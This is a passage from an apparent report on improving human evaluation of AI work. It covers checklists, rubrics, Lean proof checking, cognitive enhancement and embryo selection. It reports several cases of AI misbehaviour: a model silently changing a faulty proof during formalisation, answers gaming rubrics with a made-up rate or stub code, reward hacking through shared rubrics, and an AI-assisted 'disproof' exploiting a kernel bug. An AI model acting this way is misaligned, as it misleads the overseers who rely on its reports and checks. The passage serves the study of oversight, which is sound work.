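| Scoring guide | Choosing the criteria | Decides whether the work meets each one | An expert can say in advance what good work needs |
| Structured analysis | Organising the evidence | Judges each piece of evidence | Evaluators tend to settle on one explanation too early |
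| Formula | Weighing the findings | Supplies the findings | There are many similar cases with known outcomes |
| Proof checker | Checking every step | Checks that the statement says what was meant | The claim has an exact statement |

### Checklists

The best-known success is in surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed eight hospitals around the world as they introduced a 19-item checklist. Surgical teams had to confirm that they had done things surgeons already knew they should do, such as checking that they had the right patient and counting the sponges. Complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. The researchers compared periods before and after the checklist was introduced, so other changes at the hospitals may explain some of the improvement.

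The results were much weaker when a whole Canadian province adopted checklists. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, and they reported doing so for nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after adoption. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths.

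Ontario's patients started at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. But checklists can still help in a rich country. In a Norwegian trial by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), surgical specialties at two hospitals introduced the checklist in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Another plausible explanation for Ontario's result is that staff who are ordered to complete a form may tick a box without making the check.

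Trials in software and document review are less encouraging. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, had graduate students look for known faults in software requirements. Students with a general checklist found no more faults than students without one, but students with a procedure for finding one class of fault found more, and did no worse on other faults. A later experiment with programmers, *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance?* (2022), found no strong relationship between the guidance reviewers received and how well they did. Speich and colleagues (2023) reminded journal reviewers of ten items that reports of medical research should contain, but this did not make the published articles more complete.

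An evaluator's checklist should therefore name actions. It is harder to tick "run the program on an empty list and on a list of negative numbers, and paste the output here" without doing the work than it is to tick "consider edge cases". Suppose an evaluator forgets to try negative numbers in 40% of reviews, and when she does try them, she finds the error they reveal 90% of the time. Overall, she catches that error 54% of the time. If the checklist cuts forgetting to 5%, she catches it about 86% of the time, though the checklist doesn't help with errors she wouldn't recognise.

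### Scoring guides

A scoring guide, or rubric, sets out what good work must contain. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the guide's quality matters. They collected 1,147 pairs of AI answers in which people had preferred one answer. Experts then wrote a guide for the request behind each pair without seeing the answers, usually as four to six yes-or-no questions. Two experts drafted each guide independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts.

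Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs using both these human-written guides and guides written by an AI model. They picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human-written guides and 61% with the model-written ones. Guessing would give 50%. The model-written guides are a form of AI assistance, but the comparison shows that capable people can judge poorly when they use a poor guide.

The 92% is weaker evidence of how much a good guide improves evaluators, because nobody judged the pairs without a guide. The pairs were also unusual, because the researchers had kept those in which, for example, the worse answer was better formatted, more confident or at least one and a half times as long, or the final answer hid mistakes in the reasoning. A guide that directs attention to substance should help more on such pairs than on ordinary ones.

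In the human-written guides, experts had also done some of the evaluators' thinking for them. One request was for a program to translate every possible database query from one language to another. The experts wrote in their guide that a good answer must admit this is unrealistic and define which queries it covers. An evaluator with that guide no longer needs to notice that the request is impossible, which was the hardest part. Producing such a guide for a single request took three experts, so the 92% partly measures the experts' skill. It also measures agreement with people's preferences, which may differ from correctness.

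Results from AI judges give an indirect estimate of the missing comparison. On the full set, seven models picked the preferred answer 39–57% of the time without a guide and 73–85% of the time with human-written guides. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 56% without a guide, 75% with two human-written questions per request and 85% with eight. People may gain less, because they might avoid more of the traps without a guide.

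An organiser should write guides like these for common types of request, so that the work of writing each one is spread over many verdicts. The organiser should also mark which requirements are essential. In one of the benchmark's examples, a request called for a real professional quarterback, and an AI judge chose an answer with a fictional one because it met four of the five requirements. Human evaluators who just count how many requirements an answer meets could make the same mistake.

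### Comparing rival explanations

Intelligence agencies teach a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses, devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. An analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Evaluators could use it to decide whether a model solved a task, exploited a flaw in the test or got lucky.

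Trials give little reason to expect the method to improve verdicts. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with analysts who had not. Both groups estimated the chance that a person belonged to each of four tribes. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate. Correcting and statistically pooling the estimates, as the forecasting tournament did, helped far more. An earlier, very small trial, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008), found that the method reduced confirmation bias only among people without experience in intelligence work.

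Part of the problem may be that counting inconsistencies ignores their strength. Suppose three weak signs are each 0.8 times as likely under explanation A as under explanation B, and one strong sign is a tenth as likely under B as under A. The count is three to one against A, but if the signs are independent, together they favour A by 0.8³ × 10, or about 5 to 1. Writing down the alternatives takes little effort and may stop an evaluator from overlooking one, but the evaluator should not use the table to decide the verdict.

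### Formulas

A formula can weigh the evidence in place of the evaluator. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with predictions from a fixed rule, such as a weighted sum of test scores. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in only 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. The experts' experience made no clear difference, and the experts did relatively worse when they also had interview data.

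Much of a formula's advantage comes from its consistency. Suppose an evaluator's scores correlate at 0.40 with the truth, and at 0.64 with her own scores when she judges the same items again. If the inconsistency is random, removing it would raise the first correlation to 0.40 / √0.64, or 0.50. A formula that applied her usual weights every time could achieve this without any information she lacks. It would lose any real insight that those weights leave out, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

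The weights need not be precise. Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that adding up relevant measures with equal weights often predicts better than experts do. An organiser could ask evaluators to record how many sources they traced, how many tests failed and whether the conclusion went beyond the results, then add up the answers and check the total against items with known verdicts.

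Formulas fail when they leave out something important. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who began this debate in the 1950s, imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. If he has just broken his leg, a person should overrule the formula. But people who may overrule a formula whenever they like tend to find too many exceptions. A new kind of fault in an AI system is a real exception, and each new model may bring some. It is therefore safer to use a formula to decide which outputs get a second review than to approve them. Any evaluator should be able to add an output to the review list, but not remove one.

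### What a proof checker does

Even with checklists, scoring guides and formulas, harder work requires a better evaluator. A proof checker removes that requirement, because the evaluator has to understand what the proof claims to establish but doesn't have to be able to follow the proof.

Most mathematicians who use a proof checker use Lean, a programming language for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and shows that their sum is 2(m + n). Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows by fixed rules. If the user had written 2mn instead, the kernel would reject the step. The kernel applies the same check to a step that only five people in the world would understand.

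Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at around 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that mathematicians who subscribe to a leading AI model can now formalise their own papers too. Having an AI system write the formal proof does not count as AI assistance to the evaluator, because the kernel checks the proof and nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

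On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. The proof has 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 23 working years to read it, and longer to check it.

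*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the Lean community certified the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two tools confirmed that the proved theorem is the same as the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirms that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms (assumptions accepted without proof). Without that check, an author could "prove" any statement by adding it as an axiom.

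People still had to check that the statement was right, and they had done so beforehand. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined the version in Mathlib. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two short files contain everything the proof claims. Evaluators don't have to read the other 175,185 files, which contain the argument for it.

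### What people still have to check

A formal statement can look right and mean something else. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0 and this version does not exclude it, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false.

People would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty, closed, bounded set of numbers reaches a maximum. The correct version says there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. If the order is swapped, the statement says that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large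 as at y, which is always true, since x can be y itself. The kernel would accept a one-line proof, and someone skimming the statement might think the kernel had confirmed the theorem.

Experts make mistakes like these quite often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing formal statements of the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal, and reviewed every statement by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as written because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team mostly chose papers that were easier to formalise. They judged that 30 of the 207 papers they considered would need a major research project just to define the terms.

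Even with a proof checker, the formal statement itself can therefore be hard for an evaluator to check. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. An evaluator who can't follow those definitions doesn't know what a proof of the statement would establish.

Organisers can reduce this risk by having someone other than the AI system write the statement before the system starts on the proof. Evaluators should then try the statement on simple cases, check whether the proof is suspiciously short, and check that the assumptions can all hold at once, since contradictory assumptions allow any conclusion. Organisers can also run a planted-error test by dropping an assumption or swapping an order in some of the statements and counting how many of the changes reviewers catch.

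### Papers with and without checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not. The roughly 400 without Lean code were left for mathematicians to check in the ordinary way, and three withdrawals within a day are little evidence of how many errors remain.

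Lean code alone does not show that the main result of a paper is correct. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 results with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well have assumed that it did.

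Even when the Lean code proves the main theorem, the written argument may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and Lean's kernel accepted the result. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. They claim only that the Lean code does not show the written proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong. The code is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem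 is true, but the mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its steps.

The checker can also have faults. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the false proof also passed an old version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Lawrence Paulson is sceptical of the usual defence, which is to run an independent checker as well. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed.

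Lean's developers have since added stronger checkers. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), one of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent and the software it runs on works properly. The community used it on the Riemann proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), con-leche's creator, Breitner, reports not yet having seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. A flaw in the checker now seems a much smaller risk than a flaw in the statement.

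### Work without a formal statement

Proof checkers also work for programs, if someone can state exactly what the program should do. The earlier faulty program was meant to return the largest number in a list but returned 0 for −5, −2. An evaluator might specify that no number in the list may be larger than the result. The program meets that specification for every list, so a proof checker would certify it despite the error. The specification must also say that the result has to be in the list and that the list can't be empty. The evaluator who forgot to test negative numbers could easily forget this too, but she would have to get the specification right only once for it to cover every input.

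Most of what developers want to know about an AI system has no exact statement that could be proved. A proof can show that a program never writes to a certain folder, but nobody has an exact definition of an honest answer, a well-designed experiment or a reply that gives no useful help to someone making a weapon. An evaluator can formalise parts of these judgements, such as a calculation inside a report, and spend the time saved on the rest. But a proof that the calculation is correct may make the whole report look more reliable than it is.

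For the rest, evaluators have to fall back on checklists, guides and formulas, and a model can satisfy these without doing what their writers wanted. In one *RubricBench* example, a person asked what savings of 120,000 would come to in 30 years but didn't give an interest rate. The model-written guide checked the arithmetic, so an answer that made up a rate of 3% passed, and one that asked for the rate failed. In another, a program compiled, as its guide required, but had only comments where the main logic should have been.

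If the same guide supplies the reward in training, the model will learn to produce more answers like these. Everyone who uses the guide also shares its blind spots. An organiser can look for them by giving outputs that received full marks to experts who haven't seen the guide, much as METR asked maintainers to review software changes that had passed automated tests.

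## Drugs, brain stimulation, implants and genetic selection

Drugs, electrical stimulation, more education, brain implants and genetic selection might change how well an evaluator thinks, whereas checklists and proof checkers only make her task easier. The table compares these options and sleep, which is the cheapest.

| Method | Size of effect | Evidence | Main risk or cost | Time until a working evaluator |
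|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | Up to about 0.2 standard deviations on simple tests, no clear gain on harder tasks | Dozens of small trials, mostly of single doses | Dependence and side effects | Hours |
| Enough sleep | Restores attention that tired people have lost | Many experiments | Fewer working hours | Days |
| Brain stimulation | Near zero from one session | Many small trials with conflicting results | May improve one skill at the expense of another | Days or weeks |
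| Another year at university | About 1 IQ point at most | Large but disputed studies | A year away from work | A year |
| Implants | No known gain in judgement | Small trials with patients | Brain surgery | Unknown |
| Choosing among embryos | About 2.5 to 7 IQ points | Statistical models | Selected genes may have other effects | At least 20 years |

### Stimulants on simple tests

Most of the research is on modafinil, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, and two drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took one of these drugs or a placebo and then did mental tests. It measured the effect as the difference between the average scores on the drug and on the placebo,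 divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.2, which researchers usually call small, would lift an average person to about the 58th percentile.

| Drug | Overall effect | Clearest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), holding back automatic responses (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating what is held in working memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 0.21, not statistically significant | None |

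Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement, but their evidence doesn't quite show that. Their estimate for it is as high as the one for methylphenidate, but much less certain (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.47). The other two estimates may be too high, because 22 published papers lacked usable figures and many of them had found no effect.

Suppose evaluators' sensitivity (d′) averages 1.13, as it did for Dong's experts, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between people. If methylphenidate's overall effect carried over in full, d′ would rise by 0.21 × 0.4, or about 0.08. With false alarms still at 10%, the hit rate would rise from 44% to 47%. If the job depended entirely on sustained attention, the hit rate would reach about 51%.

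These modest figures come from short laboratory tests, which may not predict performance on real work. The meta-analysis covers only the effects of a single dose, so it doesn't show whether people who evaluate every day would keep the gain. Users also tend to think the drugs help more than the trials suggest.

### Stimulants in chess

Chess is closer to evaluation than a memory test, because players have to find the flaws in a plan. McClain (2017), in *Proven*, describes a randomised trial by Franke and colleagues in which 39 male players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo on different days. They were strong amateurs, with an average Elo rating of about 1700, according to Quartz. After each dose they played 15-minute games against a chess program set to match their strength.

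Across all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved the players' results. Learning and the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin* reports that players on the drugs averaged 9 minutes 13 seconds per game, compared with 7 minutes 17 seconds on the placebo, and ran out of time more often. When the researchers excluded the 183 games lost on time, players scored about 15% more points with modafinil and 13% more with methylphenidate. Caffeine's smaller gain was not statistically significant, according to the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology's press release *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play*.

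Leaving out games lost on time favours the drugs. Suppose players win 50 of 100 games with a drug and 50 of 100 with a placebo, but lose eight on time with the drug and three with the placebo. Without the losses on time, they win 50 of 92 games (54.3%) with the drug and 50 of 97 (51.5%) with the placebo, although the drug made no difference to their results.

Extra thinking time may explain much of the remaining gain. A 15% improvement takes a player from 50% of the points to about 57.5%, a gain of roughly 50 Elo points. Players on the drugs used about 27% more time, or a third of a doubling. If each doubling adds 144 points, as Regan's figures suggest for fast games, the extra time alone would add nearly 50. This comparison is rough because Regan measured the time players were allowed, not the time they used. But Franke and colleagues similarly concluded that the drugs made players more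 able or willing to spend time on a decision, without improving their thinking per minute. An organiser whose evaluators rush could ask them to slow down instead of giving them drugs.

### More effort on a harder problem

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested the same three drugs on the knapsack problem, which rewards systematic thinking. People choose items with different weights and values to pack the greatest total value within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth 9, and two others each weigh 5 kg and are worth 7. The first offers the most value per kilogram, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others, which together are worth 14. With a dozen items there are 4,096 combinations, so swapping items at random is a poor way to find the best one.

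Forty adults aged 18 to 35 attempted eight such problems in each of four sessions, at least a week apart. They took a different drug or a placebo each time, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. They had four minutes per attempt and rarely needed all of it.

The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. They also moved items in and out of the knapsack more often on the drugs, though modafinil's increases in time and moves were not statistically significant. The extra effort did not help them find the best solution, which they did about half the time, and they packed slightly less value on average. The value they gained per move fell with all three drugs. Their first full knapsack also had less in common with the best one, which suggests they were searching less systematically.

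People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on each drug. Regression to the mean would have narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers but not reversed their order. If evaluators react in the same way, stimulants would do most harm to the people an organiser works hardest to select. An evaluator might run more tests on a program but choose them less carefully.

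This was one small trial with a puzzle, so the result may not apply to checking a proof. The researchers also could not predict from standard cognitive tests how the drugs would affect a particular person's performance on the knapsack problem, so an organiser couldn't use those tests to choose evaluators who would benefit.

The risks are better established than the benefits. Roberts and colleagues describe methylphenidate as having a high potential for abuse, and modafinil a lower one. Klaus Lieb, who helped run the chess trial, warned McClain of severe side effects and dependency, especially with repeated use, and a full-time evaluator would take the drugs repeatedly.

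### Sleep and brain stimulation

Stimulants help tired people more than rested ones, but *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* reports that repeated doses of modafinil did not stop performance from declining over a long period without sleep. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of drug and non-drug enhancement, concludes that drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training.

Lack of sleep mainly affects the kind of attention an evaluator needs when faults are rare. Lim and Dinges (2010) combined experiments in which people went without sleep for up to two days. Lapses of attention increased by 0.78 standard deviations, while accuracy on reasoning problems fell by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. People may not notice the decline. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited healthy adults to six hours of sleep or less a night for two weeks. Their performance dropped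 as much as it would have after one or two nights without sleep, yet they felt only slightly sleepy. Limiting late shifts should therefore bring some benefit, but none for evaluators who already sleep enough.

The most common form of brain stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any cognitive measure, though other researchers disputed how they grouped the studies. Repeated sessions may do more. Grover and colleagues (2022) stimulated the brains of older adults for 20 minutes a day on four days, and their memory for word lists was still better a month later. Young specialists may benefit less, and remembering a list is a very different task from finding a flaw in an argument.

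Stimulation may also impair abilities that a narrow test would not measure. In an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013), stimulating one brain region helped people learn new number symbols but made them worse at using the symbols automatically. Stimulating another region had the opposite effects.

### Another year of education

School seems to raise intelligence test scores. The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), which covered 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*. Starting school a year earlier raised scores by 5.23 IQ points, an extra year of basic education by 2.06, and an extra year of higher education by 1.20. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the largest of these gains is only about a third of a standard deviation.

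Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven to nine years at different times in different areas. The timing was essentially random, so the reform is a good natural experiment on how schooling affects intelligence. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* cites an analysis of over 100,000 Norwegian men that estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling.

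The figure for higher education, which matters most for adult evaluators, is the least certain. The studies behind it compare people who scored the same on an earlier test but then spent different lengths of time in education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions whether higher education has any effect, because the earlier tests are imperfect. Suppose two people score 110 at age 18, one on a bad day and the other on a good day. The one who had a bad day is more likely to go to university and will probably score higher on a later test, even if university added nothing.

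It is also unclear whether education improves general ability or only specific skills. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that children aged 9 to 11 with more schooling did better on tests of knowledge, reasoning and working memory. But *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* followed people from age 11 to about 70 and found that the pattern of their scores fitted gains in specific skills better than a gain in general ability.

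For an organiser, a gain of 1.2 IQ points matters less than what the evaluator studies. It is only 0.08 standard deviations, far too little to notice in one person's verdicts. A chemistry degree would help an evaluator judge chemistry even if it added nothing to general ability.

### What implants do for patients

In 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, a company that makes brain–computer interfaces. He used it to play chess online by moving a cursor with his thoughts, but he still had to work out which moves were good.

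Speech implants work in a similar way. Card and colleagues (2024) implanted electrodes in the brain of a man who had largely lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease. As he tried to speak, a computer translated his brain activity into about 32 words a minute and got 97.5% of them right. The implant greatly improved his ability to communicate, but it only conveyed words he had already chosen.

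Faster communication would do little for a healthy evaluator. If she spends ten minutes on an item, including 30 seconds typing her verdict, an implant that eliminated the typing would save 5% of her time. She would still need to read and understand the work.

Research on memory comes closer to enhancement. Hampson and colleagues (2018) studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. They recorded patterns of brain activity during successful attempts at a memory task, then stimulated the same region with similar patterns. Patients' memory improved by about a third, but the study was small, the patients had a brain disorder, and the task was to remember images. Surgeons would need much stronger evidence before operating on healthy people, so any date for when evaluators could use such implants would be a guess. An implant that passed on a language model's advice would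 count as AI assistance, however closely it was connected to the brain.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can test each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated how much parents could raise a child's expected IQ by choosing the embryo with the best genes for intelligence.

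The gain depends on how many embryos there are and how well the score predicts IQ. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that only half the genetic variation counts, because the other half lies between families and parents choose among their own embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is therefore

gain = i × 15 × √(R² / 2)

where R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts, and i is how far the best of the embryos should be above their average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos, i is 1.54. The first row below gives Shulman and Bostrom's estimates, which correspond to an R² of 50%. The others apply the formula to less accurate scores.

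| Share of variation predicted | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |
| 19% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| 14% | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 12.9 |

Real scores were much weaker when researchers first tested the idea. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the scores then available. In most of the large families they studied, the grown child with the highest score for height was not the tallest. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the limit at 9 points for choosing the best of ten embryos, even with a score that captured all the effects of common variants.

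Genetic scores also have to predict differences between siblings, which is harder than predicting differences between strangers. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores partly reflected whether people came from well-off families, which doesn't help in choosing between two embryos with the same parents.

Nucleus Genomics, an American company, has sold embryo comparisons since June 2025 and introduced new prediction models in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports the company's claim of a 14.3-point gap in estimated IQ between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The company puts the best embryo's advantage over an average one at 7.2 points. This matches what the formula gives if the model predicts 19% of the variation, as the company says it does.

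Even with an expected gain of 7 points, an embryo picked at random from the other nine would have grown into a more intelligent person than the selected one about three times in ten, assuming siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5. The company tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, and Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* warns that there is little guarantee such predictions will work for other people.

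On 11 September 2026, the National Advertising Division, which reviews advertising on behalf of American industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found that the company had not shown it could identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus will appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) had already concluded that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening even for disease, and that doctors should not use it to select nonmedical traits.

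### From IQ points to better verdicts

Even if the company is right, 7.2 extra IQ points would improve an evaluator's work only slightly. That is 0.48 standard deviations of IQ, and general mental ability correlates with job performance at 0.23 to 0.31 in the studies that Sackett and colleagues reviewed. If extra IQ improved performance in line with those correlations, performance would rise by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. Selecting the best of a thousand embryos, for a gain of 24.3 points, would raise it by 0.37 to 0.50. Picking the top tenth of applicants by structured interview should raise it by about 0.74, and takes weeks, while embryo selection takes decades.

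General ability may matter more for the hardest evaluation than for ordinary jobs, and a small rise in the average can greatly increase the number of very high scorers. If everyone in a generation gained 7.2 IQ points, about four times as many people would score above 145. But IVF accounts for only a small share of births. If one child in 30 gained that much, the number above 145 would grow by about 11%.

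An embryo chosen in December 2026 could turn 20 in 2047 and become a specialist with a doctorate some years later. AI systems' time horizons will probably have doubled many times by then. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

They saw more potential in making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which could greatly increase the number of embryos. In a proposal called iterated embryo selection, scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos and choose again. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* explains that this could compress several generations into far less time than a child takes to grow up, and raise a trait by several standard deviations. Shulman and Bostrom's estimates allow for a gain of up to 65 IQ points after five rounds with ten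 embryos each. The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Nobody knows whether the scores would still predict intelligence so far outside the range of people used to build them, and the resulting child would still need about two decades to grow up.

### Enhancement with a halt to AI

Some advocates of strong enhancement accept that it is too slow to keep pace with AI, and want to stop AI development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that today's researchers are not close to being able to control an AI system much more intelligent than people, and may not get a second chance if the first attempt fails. They call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and see making people smarter as one promising use of the time gained.

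The argument assumes that a few exceptional people could solve problems that many ordinary researchers could not. Its advocates also expect more intelligent people to keep recognisably human motives, whereas nobody can be sure what goals an AI system has. If both are true, waiting 20 or 30 years could be worthwhile, but only if AI development is halted in the meantime.

One objection is that enhanced people might use their abilities to build more powerful AI sooner, particularly if the halt were weak. Another is that governments would have to keep the halt in place for decades while the incentive to break it grew. A correlation between IQ and ordinary job performance also can't show that people far above today's range would solve the control problem.

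Some advocates hope to shorten the wait by editing adults' genes. This would require safely making many edits in a large number of brain cells, which nobody has done. Many of the relevant variants may also act mainly while the brain is developing, so changing them in an adult could have little effect.

### Ethical objections

Some people object to choosing children for intelligence even if it works. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a report from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that embryo screening stigmatises disability and erodes unconditional love between parents and children. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that some families are already buying a possible advantage that others can't afford. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) objects that companies press parents to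 help their children compete from the first moments of life. A programme to produce evaluators would also face the objection that it created people for a purpose they had not agreed to.

*Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which 61% of people would screen embryos for nonmedical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. This shows demand for embryo screening but does not answer the objections about fairness or the child's interests.

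Adults can consent to taking a drug, but their consent means less if their job depends on it. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* describes scholars who regard cognitive enhancement as a social duty, and others who want regulation because of possible long-term harm to health. If an organiser ranked evaluators on a leaderboard and some took stimulants, the others might feel they had to do the same to keep their jobs. The knapsack trial suggests that the stimulants could also make their decisions worse.

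## Forecasting, where people and AI are measured on one scale

The amount of AI progress that better human judgement can offset depends on how fast AI improves at the same task. Researchers have rarely scored people and AI systems on the same kind of task for long enough to measure this. Forecasting is the best exception, and it has a well-studied group of top human forecasters, the superforecasters, to compare AI with.

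### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test made up entirely of questions about the future, so a model can't have memorised the answers from its training data. A program issues new questions every two weeks. Some are dataset questions, which it generates from regularly updated statistics, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a given month. The others are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

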